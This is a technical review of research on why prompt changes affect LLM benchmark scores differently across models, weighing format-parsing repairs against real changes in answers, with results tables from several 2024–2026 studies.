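It can be hard to write format instructions that give no help with the task itself. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a model had to write regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings). Output instructions raised success from 14.3% to 71.4% on the easiest level and from 4.8% to 23.8% on the hardest, while step-by-step reasoning and an optimised prompt added little. These gains are weaker evidence for the repair view than they appear, because the instructions also specified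 the syntax of the patterns, and a model that doesn't know which symbols it may use is missing part of the task.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Chen, Chen and Kong tested a separate prompt on eight Qwen3 models. They call this prompt a "contract" because it specifies the JSON keys the benchmark requires. This table compares its effect under the two kinds of scoring. The last column shows how much of the change is due to key names.

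| Model | Change, strict | Change, canonicalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +19.3 | +17.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +13.3 | +12.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +20.3 | −9.0 | +29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.3 | +4.7 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.0 | −10.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.7 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −17.0 | −17.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −7.7 | −7.7 | 0.0 |

With the prompt, 61 more of Qwen3-4B's 300 answers were marked correct under strict scoring, a gain of 20.3 points, but the model made 27 fewer correct calls when key names were ignored. Someone choosing prompts by strict score would have kept this one and might have concluded that it made the model better at calling functions.

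The repair view explains the gains in this result but not the losses. If a prompt only changes how a model writes its answers, accuracy under canonicalised scoring should stay about the same. A fall of 9.0 points means the model chose worse functions or inputs, or broke the format in some way that renaming keys doesn't fix. The view also doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B lost 8.0 points with the format-only prompt. That model already used the right key 89% of the time, so repairs should have changed its score very little.

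These are single runs without reported error margins. For similar comparisons in the study, the 95% intervals extend four to seven points either way, so losses of eight or nine points are probably real. *The Format Tax* (2026) found similar losses when Qwen3-32B answered in a single turn without reasoning first. Asking it for JSON lowered its scores by about four to ten points, depending on the prompt, even with lenient scoring. With reasoning or a second turn, its scores mostly rose.

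The two smallest models pose a different problem for the view that prompt gains mostly repair unreadable answers, because renaming keys explains less than two points of their gains. These models may have been breaking the format in other ways, or the prompt may have helped them choose better calls. Canonicalised scoring is too narrow to distinguish between these explanations.

### Copied placeholders

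Some models fail because they follow a format instruction too literally. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reused an earlier paper's prompt, which asked for the final answer "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`". Qwen3-8B copied the word ANSWER into the box on 43.8% of 10,000 mathematics questions. Other models never produced a box, often because they began to reason and reached the 50-token limit.

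The researchers then added one worked example to the prompt, "What is 1+1?" with the answer `\boxed{2}`. The example teaches no useful mathematics, so this is close to a format-only prompt. The table combines outputs with no box and outputs with a copied placeholder into one total.

| Model | No usable answer, before | No usable answer, after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
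| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.4% | 39.6% | 0.5% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 0.0% | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 16.3% | 19.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 19.2% |

These results fit the repair view almost exactly. The four models that had been failing to follow the format gained between 12 and 34 points, while LLaMA-3.2-3B, which already followed it, gained nothing. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy among usable answers went from about 40% to 37%, so its whole gain came from producing more usable answers. The exception is Qwen1.5-MoE, which gained three points although it had very few failures to repair. With 10,000 questions, that gain is too large to be chance, so the example must have changed some of the model's answers.

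The Qwen3-32B result shows that output can be unreadable for two different reasons. Gemma wrote a correct answer inside a code fence, and a better parser could have recovered it. Qwen3-32B was often cut off before it reached an answer, so there was nothing to recover. On the hardest fifth of the questions, it scored 5.6% with the worked example and the 50-token limit. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens let it finish reasoning and increased its score to 37.0%. A prompt that makes a model answer immediately can reduce parse failures and still leave most of the model's ability unused.

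Format repair can also make other techniques look effective. The earlier paper introduced a small network that picks which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question, and reported improved accuracy. When Westerhoff and colleagues reran the method with its original prompt, it improved accuracy only on models where that prompt broke the answer format. Adding the worked example eliminated the gain on every model they tried.

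### Prompts that repair one model and break another

The repair view explains why a prompt might do nothing for a second model. It can also explain why a prompt might do harm, since an instruction that fixes one model's format can disrupt another's. When Westerhoff and colleagues changed the wording to ask for a boxed answer and no explanation, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.1% to 22.1%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 22.1% to 5.1%, with no box in 91.2% of its outputs. The grading code and the markup around the prompt also changed, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But when the researchers kept this setup and also wrote the start of the model's reply for it, every output had a box and Qwen3-8B scored 31.6%, so most of its drop was a formatting failure.

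Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found a similar pattern with two small models on two tasks. In the extraction task, the models extracted details such as invoice numbers from a text and returned them as JSON. In the retrieval task, they answered questions from supplied documents and cited them. Each task had 30 cases, and the table shows how many each model passed. The "generic rules" were general-purpose instructions added to the end of the user's message, and the full prompt was a longer set of instructions placed before the conversation.

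| Task | Model | Basic prompt | With generic rules | With full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Extraction | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Retrieval | Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Retrieval | Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 |

The extraction gains almost certainly come from repairing unreadable answers. A response passes only if all of it is valid JSON with the required keys, and with the basic prompt the models often added code fences or explanations. Still, this view isn't enough to predict which instruction will work. Both models were failing badly, and the generic rules fixed most of Qwen's failures but almost none of Llama's.

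The same rules cut Qwen's retrieval score from 26 to 9 while slightly raising Llama's. To pass a retrieval case, an answer generally needs both a citation marker and certain expected words. Qwen may have stopped writing the markers, which would be a format failure, or it may have given worse answers. Commey lists both kinds of failure but doesn't count them separately, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

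The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to the choice of 30 cases. However, Commey generated many of the cases from templates, ran each prompt once, and wrote the tasks, prompts and checks alone. We can tell from these results that such reversals happen, but we can tell little about how common they are.

### Following each question through the change

Looking at what happened to individual questions is one way to tell repaired answers from better ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, using a long prompt for diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine. The prompt requires the model to check every candidate diagnosis against every piece of evidence, rule out at least half of the candidates and give its conclusion on a single line. They tested it on 200 cases, each with ten options.

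The prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 26.7 points, but the model had previously produced a readable answer in only 38.5% of cases. Qwen3-32B, which always produced a readable answer, lost 8.7 points. DeepSeek's score rose by 36.3 points in the 157 cases where it had sometimes or always failed to answer, and fell by 8.5 points in the other 43, where it had answered every time. The prompt's elaborate procedure for reasoning about evidence therefore seems to have helped only by getting the model to finish.

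This comparison has two problems. First, DeepSeek had four times as many tokens available with the new prompt, which could have helped it finish. The gain was even larger in cases where the model had responded too quickly to have used the extra tokens, but only 17 cases met the researchers' strictest test for this. Second, the 8.5-point loss may be exaggerated, because the 43 cases are by definition ones where the original prompt always got an answer, while the new prompt could still fail on some of them.

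Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, have a more exact method. They studied prompts that ask a model to review and revise its own answer, and they compared each question's first and final answers. The change in score is the sum of three parts:

change = (wrong to right − right to wrong, where both answers are readable) + (unreadable to right) − (right to unreadable)

The first part is the effect on content, and the other two are effects of format. This split avoids a weakness in the first section's formula, in which accuracy among readable outputs can change just because different questions become readable.

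Revision seemed to make models worse with one version of the prompts, because the revised answers often ran out of tokens. It seemed to make them better with a second version, because the first answers were then more likely to be unreadable and revising gave the model another chance. The content part of the change was small both times. Two much larger models showed the same pattern. Across five combinations of model and task, revision raised the score by as much as 27.5 points, but the content part was exactly zero in all five.

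The format parts may include some real changes, because nobody knows whether an unreadable first answer was right. To test this, the researchers took the models' existing reasoning and used constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, to get a readable answer from it. If format explained the whole effect, the total change should then have shrunk to the content part. It shrank a median of 71% of the way. Format therefore explained most of the effect, but something else may account for the rest. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed the content of their answers, frequently for the worse.

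This failure does not seem to be limited to small or old models, given the results for the larger models and the gains that frontier models got from answer clean-up in *The IOL-AI Challenge*.

### Why prompt searches find format repairs

An optimiser given only a score gets the same reward for making an answer readable to the parser as for making it correct, and readability is often easier to fix. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K. The model had correctly answered 91, but the parser took the last number in the response, which was 10. The optimised prompt ended with an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end of the response. With that prompt, the model wrote only one number in its last sentence, and the answer was marked correct.

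The function-calling skills probably worked in a similar way. GPT-4o wrote them from high-scoring outputs, which disproportionately had the right key names because scoring was strict. The skills included an instruction to use `name` and `arguments`. Chen, Chen and Kong then had Qwen3-32B write a new skill from a mixture of high- and low-scoring outputs, and it did not mention the keys. Qwen3-8B gained 11.3 points with the first skill and lost 7.7 with the second. The model writing the skill, its instructions and the examples all changed, so the missing key names may not explain the whole difference.

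If this account is right, an optimiser should find other kinds of improvement when the scoring already tolerates bad formatting. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) provides such a case with HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. The initial prompt asked for only a JSON object, but the model put a code fence around it in 370 of 450 outputs. The scoring ignored the fence, so removing it could not raise the score.

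Three optimisers still found prompts that scored higher. With these prompts, the model wrote some reasoning before the JSON in 26% to 62% of outputs, depending on the optimiser, compared with 3% originally. The reasoning may have improved the answers, though the study didn't test its effect separately. These gains cannot have come from repairing the fence. A strict parser would reject every output that began with reasoning, so the better answers in those outputs would get no credit.

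## The case that models really do respond differently to the same prompt

Parsing failures cannot explain why a model gives more wrong answers when the parser can read all of them. The opposing view is that an instruction also changes the answers a model reaches, and that the effect on accuracy differs between models in size and sometimes in direction. If so, prompts would often fail to transfer even with a perfect parser.

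The ANLI experiment, where models reacted differently with no parser involved, and Qwen3-32B's loss from a format-only prompt both suggest that the differences between models are real. The best evidence comes from a larger study of how asking for a particular output format affects accuracy.

### The cost of asking for a format

*The Format Tax*, from April 2026, compares freeform answers, where the prompt specifies no format, with answers in JSON, XML (which puts each value between named tags), Markdown (a light notation for headings and lists) and LaTeX. A format should affect only how an answer looks, so the researchers call any loss of accuracy a "format tax". They tested six open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models available through an API. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 multiple-choice graduate-level science questions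 (GPQA-Diamond) and 500 multiple-choice logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

The scoring was designed to keep parse failures out of the result. A program first tried to read the requested structure, then searched the text for an answer if that failed. On MATH-500 this still missed correct answers, such as "10%" where the reference was 10, so the researchers switched to an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether an answer matches the reference in meaning. The judge reduced the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so misread answers accounted for only about a third of the apparent loss.

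The table shows average accuracy over the three benchmarks and how it changed when the prompt asked for a format. The last column shows the results when constrained decoding was also used.

| Model | Freeform | Format request | Request and constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
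| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, while three of the four API models did not. The same kind of request lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 5.2 points and raised its successor's by 2.5.

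For the open-weight models, the researchers tested 144 combinations of model, benchmark, format and decoding method. In each, they compared how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. The difference was statistically significant in 76 combinations, with 72 losses and four gains. If formats made no difference, about seven of the 144 would be significant by chance, split roughly evenly between gains and losses. Chance could therefore explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Most of the losses were on MATH-500 (40) and ZebraLogic (26).

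The number 72 overstates how much independent evidence there is. The researchers took one answer per question at temperature 1, a fairly random setting, and compared all of a model's results on a benchmark with the same freeform run. If that run happened to go well, every format would look worse, but this is unlikely to have happened for all six models.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. GPT-5.4 nano's gain comes entirely from ZebraLogic, where the formats raised its score by 7.4 to 13.5 points. On the other two benchmarks, its score fell slightly on average. The researchers examined 100 puzzles that GPT-5.4 nano had solved only with a format, and 100 that Grok had solved only with one. In most cases, the freeform answer had failed because the model reasoned to the wrong conclusion, not because the scoring misread a letter. The researchers suggest that a template helps these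 models work through the clues more reliably, but they did not test this directly.

In a separate test on 500 writing tasks, an LLM judge rated the whole text, so parsing failures can't explain the differences in ratings. When the prompt asked for LaTeX, Qwen3-8B's rating fell by 13.7 points and GPT-5 nano's by 4.8. The markup itself might have lowered the ratings, so the researchers removed it and had the judge rate the remaining prose. The losses were still 10.1 and 4.0 points.

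### The request or the decoder

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason significantly worse when they have to follow a format. In November 2024, .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding tool Outlines, published a reply by Kurt. *Say What You Mean* called the paper's claims "very serious accusations" and disputed that the paper's three sets of evaluations supported them.

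Constrained decoding could plausibly do harm. When it blocks a token, it scales up the probabilities of the others:

p′(next token) ∝ p(next token) × 1 if the format allows the token, or × 0 if it does not.

The rule checks only the next token. Suppose a model would begin with "Let's" 90% of the time and with an opening brace 10% of the time. Under a JSON constraint, it must begin with the brace and then continue from an opening it would otherwise rarely produce. Several research groups have built more elaborate decoders to correct this distortion.

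But constrained decoding normally comes with a prompt that asks for the format, and the prompt itself could be lowering accuracy. *The Format Tax* separates the two effects by running the same prompt with and without the constraint. On average, the request alone lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it with the request alone. Constrained decoding made far more outputs valid but did not recover the lost accuracy.

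These results support Tam and colleagues' claim that formats can make models less accurate. They also suggest that constrained decoding, which Kurt defended, usually causes the smaller part of the drop in accuracy.

GPT-5.4 nano is an exception. Compared with its freeform score on MATH-500, its score with constrained decoding was about the same in JSON but 59.4 points lower in XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Given the same XML prompt and constraint, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5% and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. The researchers think the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON, but this is a guess because the model is closed.

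### Formats that cut reasoning short

The leading explanation for the loss is that a model asked to use a specific format has to reason and format in the same text, so it reasons less. A language model can build on what it has already written, so it may get the answer wrong if it leaves out intermediate steps.

Some of the evidence for this is only a correlation. The researchers compared about 110,000 pairs of freeform and formatted outputs and found that 71% of the formatted ones were shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens over all pairs. Correct freeform answers were least likely to become wrong when the two outputs had similar lengths. More than 40% became wrong when the format shortened the output most, but so did more than 40% when it lengthened the output most, which lost reasoning doesn't explain. Hard questions may explain part of the pattern, since they probably produce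 both more variable lengths and less stable answers.

The stronger evidence comes from separating answering from formatting. In the two-pass method, the model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format. Once the reasoning is finished, a second prompt asks the model to put its answer into the required format. Compared with formatting in a single pass, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in two. The average improvement was 6.8 points. OLMo 3 7B had lost four to seven points on each benchmark in a single pass, and with two passes it scored one to four points above its freeform baseline.

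The two-pass results can also show when a loss doesn't come from worse reasoning. When Qwen3-8B received a formal description of the LaTeX format but no examples, its ZebraLogic score fell by 31.3 points in a single pass and by 36.3 when it converted its finished answer to LaTeX in a second pass. Converting a finished answer can't damage the reasoning behind it, so the model was probably miswriting its answers, or the scoring was misreading them. With examples instead of the formal description, the single-pass score fell by 9.5 points and the two-pass score rose by 4.5. So despite the lenient scoring, some of the measured format tax is probably still a formatting problem.

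Letting a model "think" in a hidden scratchpad before it answers has a similar effect. The prompt still specifies a format, but the model seems to ignore it while thinking. At most 3% of the sentences in any model's scratchpad mentioned formats, and questions that needed long thinking when the answer was freeform also tended to need it when the answer had a required format. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, and reduced it in 11.

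Thinking did not help every model, however. OLMo 3 7B's freeform score on ZebraLogic fell from 69.3% to 51.7% when thinking was on. Its formatted answers were then about as accurate as its freeform ones, but only because the freeform ones had got worse, so it would be misleading to count this as a recovery.

The two-pass experiment is good evidence that combining reasoning and formatting causes much of the loss. Shorter outputs may be the reason, but that is less certain. The experiment also doesn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok avoided the loss, since thinking was off for them too in the main comparison.

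### Habits from training

Models may also have learned different habits about how to answer. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 models the same MMLU questions with the options labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals. The prompt told the model to respond with only the label. Here is the accuracy of five of the models:

| Model | A/B/C/D | 1/2/3/4 | I/II/III/IV |
|---|---|---|---|
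| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.03 | 64.37 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.00 | 63.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.10 | 65.38 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.35 | 70.80 | 67.94 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.12 | 72.28 | 71.55 |

At first sight, this is strong evidence that models respond differently to the same prompt. Changing the labels lowers Phi-3's score from 64% to zero but hardly affects OLMo's. Unfamiliar labels can't explain Phi-3's failure, because it also failed with letters, the most common labels.

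But the scoring accepted only an exact match with the correct label. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, Lim and Lim also counted how often each model gave any valid label. For the smaller Phi-3 the figures were 97.11% with numbers and 0.01% with letters. Its near-zero accuracy therefore reflects how it wrote its answers, and doesn't show that it chose different ones. (The results for the larger Phi-3 on this test contradict each other. It supposedly got 30.45% of the lettered questions right without ever giving a valid letter.)

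When the options were lettered, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid letter only 15.00% of the time, but the figure rises to 91.04% if numbers also count as valid. It usually answered with a number instead of a letter, such as "2" instead of "B". Phi-3 did not do this, since its figure stays near zero even when numbers count.

This study mostly supports the repair explanation, because the difference it measures between the models is in how they write an answer.

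It's also unclear where these habits come from. Lim and Lim conclude that they begin in the initial training on large amounts of text, before post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They compared five models with their versions from before post-training, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Post-training narrowed the gap between label types in five of the ten comparisons and widened it in the other five. Phi-3 was not among the five models, so nobody has shown where its habit came from.

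*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a study of Gemma 2 2B's internal activity as it labelled online comments. With the starting prompt, a simple classifier could already read most of the label information from the activity about halfway through the model's layers. GEPA, the optimiser from the ANLI experiment, then found a prompt that scored higher, but most of the gain came from writing the labels in the required order and disappeared when scoring ignored order.

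Two other methods add trained numerical values, instead of words, to the model's input or to each of its layers. They did better than GEPA's prompt, scoring 0.777 and 0.805 against its 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1 when label order was ignored. So what a model receives alongside a question can change which labels it chooses, even though a better-worded prompt mostly didn't here. The experiment tested only one model, so it cannot show whether others would react the same way.

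### Instructions that newer models may not need

Another possibility is that newer models already do what an older prompt told them to do. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested this on Python programming tasks with three pairs of older and newer models. They ran each program against a set of tests and left out any task where they could not extract code from every output, so formatting is unlikely to explain the results.

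The table shows how many of 195 tasks each model solved with each of five prompts, averaged over three runs. The contrastive prompt contains two correct examples with reasoning and two with scrambled reasoning.

| Model | Task only | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 71.3 |
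| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

Adding two examples to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 Turbo solve about eight more tasks and GPT-4o about two more. Between older and newer Qwen models, the effect instead rose from a loss of four tasks to a gain of nearly two. Telling the model to reason step by step helped Mistral 7B and hurt Mistral Large, but Mistral Large is many times bigger as well as newer, so age may not be the reason.

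Rudyk and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that the newer GPT models have "internalized" the help that such prompts used to give. If GPT-4o had internalized the benefit of the examples, it should have scored about 90 without them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with them, but it scored 82.7. It gained less from the examples even though it had plenty of room to improve. It failed more than half of the tasks, and the contrastive prompt raised its score to 90.3.

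Even the decline in the GPT family is uncertain. The study partly repeats an earlier one that also tested GPT-4o with and without examples. On the same 195 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 percentage points in the earlier study but by just over one point in the new one. The gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.3 points, so with the earlier GPT-4o figure there would be almost no decline.

All six models are also old now. It's plausible that current models benefit less from prompt engineering, but this study is weak evidence for that.

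### Prompts that help some models and hurt others

When a prompt helps one model and hurts another, the difference is harder to explain away than when it helps both by different amounts, because a lack of room to improve can't make a model worse.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested the same prompts in several layouts and found that the better layout differed between two generations of OpenAI models. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a version of GPT-4 scored 73.9% with JSON and 81.2% with Markdown. The study did not measure how much of these differences came from answers that could not be parsed.

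Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, found mixed effects on a more practical task. Models had to find 40 deliberate violations of a journal's guidelines in a manuscript. One prompt asked for all violations, and the other added a checklist that divided the guidelines into eight areas without giving away any answers. Of the 14 models that received both prompts, nine found more violations with the checklist, two found fewer, and three found none with either prompt.

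Much of this reflects whether a model returned usable output rather than how skilfully it found violations. The largest gains came from models that had returned nothing usable with the simple prompt. Among the seven models that Ozaki counts as producing output with both prompts, the change ranged from two fewer violations found to eleven more. One 14-gigabyte model had repeated a single finding 358 times with the simple prompt and scored 4 out of 40. With the checklist, it stopped repeating itself and scored 19.

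Across all the model and prompt combinations, 12 runs found no violations, but few of these were ordinary parse failures. In five of them, the output contained no findings that the program could recover. The other seven ran out of tokens while reasoning, ran out of time, or stopped after about a hundred tokens, so a better parser would not have helped.

Two similar models that worked normally with both prompts are more informative. With the checklist, Qwen3.8 27B went from finding 29 violations to 33, and Qwen3.6 27B went from 23 to 30. Qwen3.8 improved only on violations that a reader can spot in a single place, from 19 to 24, and dropped from 10 to 9 on those that require comparing different parts of the manuscript. Qwen3.6 improved on both types, from 18 to 21 and from 5 to 9. The checklist seems to have helped the two models in different ways, but with one manuscript and differences of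 a few violations, this is only suggestive. Ozaki does not claim to know the cause.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models with prompts written as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables. In the first experiment, the models had to write a short essay while following up to 160 rules, and a program checked every rule. For most models, where the rules appeared mattered at least as much as how they were laid out. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of the rules when all 160 were in the user's message instead of the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Qwen 35B gained 5.1 points and Qwen 27B lost 1.8, though the smaller change could be noise. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change.

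Layout had little effect on most models, but when Gemini was given 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 points lower with the rules in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower with them in a table. Eliav read the affected responses and found that the layout had changed whether Gemini delivered an essay at all, since many contained only the end of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules.

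The second experiment shows how easily a test can hide differences between prompts. The models answered questions about a long invented reference work, so they could not have learned the facts in training. With up to about 64,000 tokens of text, every model got at least 98% right in every layout. There was no room for one layout to do better than another. With longer texts, large differences appeared:

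| Model and text length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |

Plain text was by far the worst layout for Haiku, even though it used the fewest tokens. For Sonnet, it was the worst at one length and the best at the next. Each figure rests on only 20 questions, asked three times each, so the smaller differences mean little, but Haiku's gap of more than 40 points is much too large to dismiss.

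Sonnet dropped to 66.7% with Markdown, and three quarters of its wrong answers were statements that it had insufficient information. A parser can easily read a refusal, so these answers show a real difference in how the model responded to the layout. But the layout may have changed Sonnet's willingness to answer more than its ability to find the fact.

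## What happens when the same outputs are scored again by a different parser

One way to separate the two explanations is to save a model's outputs and change only the parser, so that any change in the score comes from the parser. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, and three parsers scored the saved text. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after four hash signs gave 87.87%, and looking for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

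To analyse a gain this way, researchers score both sets of outputs, from before and after the change, with two parsers. The original parser gives the reported gain. A second parser, which should be able to read every common form of answer, gives the answer gain. The difference is the format gain:

reported gain = answer gain + format gain

Canonicalised scoring, which accepted several key names in function calls, is one example of a second parser. How well rescoring separates format gains from answer gains depends on the second parser's accuracy. If it also misses some of the old answers, part of the format gain will look like an answer gain.

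### A gain from training that was mostly format

Lyu made the most thorough split of this kind, but for gains from training rather than from prompts. The models were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful outputs more likely. The problems are mostly mathematics and code, but the trained models often also score higher on general tests such as MMLU. Lyu wanted to know how much of that improvement came from better answers. Both models in each comparison received the same question and instructions, so the study shows how a parser can distort a comparison between models, but not how a prompt affects scores.

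Lyu copied parsers from public code. Two read only the last `\boxed{}`. A third, from the Qwen2.5-Math project, also reads letters in the text, and a fourth looks for a line such as "Answer: B". For the second scoring, Lyu wrote a parser that looks for a letter first in a box, then after "the answer is" or "Answer:", then alone on a line, then after "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter, it marks the answer wrong.

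The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. With the public parsers, training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points. With Lyu's parser, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from output format.

The trained models boxed their answers more often than the original models did. Among the outputs in which Lyu's parser found an answer, 58.3% of those from the trained models contained a box, compared with 26.6% of those from the original models. The gap was wider on questions where neither model reached the token limit (81.9% against 34.7%), so truncation doesn't explain it. On mathematics questions with free-form answers, both groups of models boxed at least 96% of their answers, and the box-only parsers measured almost no format gain.

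To check that the result did not depend on the new parser, Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses. Two models identified the option chosen in each response, without access to the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the response, and a third settled disagreements. By this method, 77% of the reported gain was format gain, which leaves an answer gain of about five points instead of four. The sample is too small to distinguish 77% from 82%.

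### How far the 82% applies

The size of the format gain depends heavily on the parser. These are the gains that different parsers found in the same outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor on 500 ARC-Challenge questions:

| Parser | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Last box only (two parsers) | +30.6 |
| Lyu's parser | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's parser | +1.0 |
| "Answer:" line only | −1.8 |

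In this case, even 9.8 points is probably too high. Lyu's parser found no answer in 56 of the original model's outputs and seven of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's parser found the correct answer in 43 of those 56, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. The language models that read a sample of 80 questions scored both models at 90.0%, so training may not have improved these answers at all.

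When the public parsers scored the same outputs, their highest and lowest reported gains differed by a median of 15 points across all Lyu's combinations of models, benchmark and prompt. On its own comparisons, Qwen2.5-Math's parser had a format share of 56%, while the two box-only parsers had 83% and 85%. Lyu included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which favours cases where the format gain was large. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

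The result may also be specific to a few models. Three pairs built on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the reported gain. On a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The original 32B model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it, and its successor rarely used a box unless asked. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the model's size, the training recipe or something else caused the difference.

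Changing the prompt can also change the format share. It was 86% with a prompt that didn't request a box and 79% with one that did, because the original models used the box more often when asked. In a pilot with a different instruction, the share for one pair on MMLU was only 31%. The original model gave no readable answer in 45.2% of its outputs, and the trained model gave none in 24.2%. When they did give an answer, the original model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%. Most of the answer gain in the pilot therefore came from stating an answer more often rather than from choosing better ones.

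The 82% figure shows that a difference in where two models write their answers can produce most of an apparent difference in ability. Lyu acknowledges that the figure is not an estimate of how much of any published gain is due to format.

### Twelve templates and an LLM judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the large differences between prompts found in earlier studies came from the models or from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's response.

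One of their measures was whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. For two templates and *K* models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates, using the same four models for both kinds of scoring:

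| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |

(The first three rows use four open models. NarrativeQA uses Llama 3.1 and three commercial models, because the stories were too long for the other open ones.)

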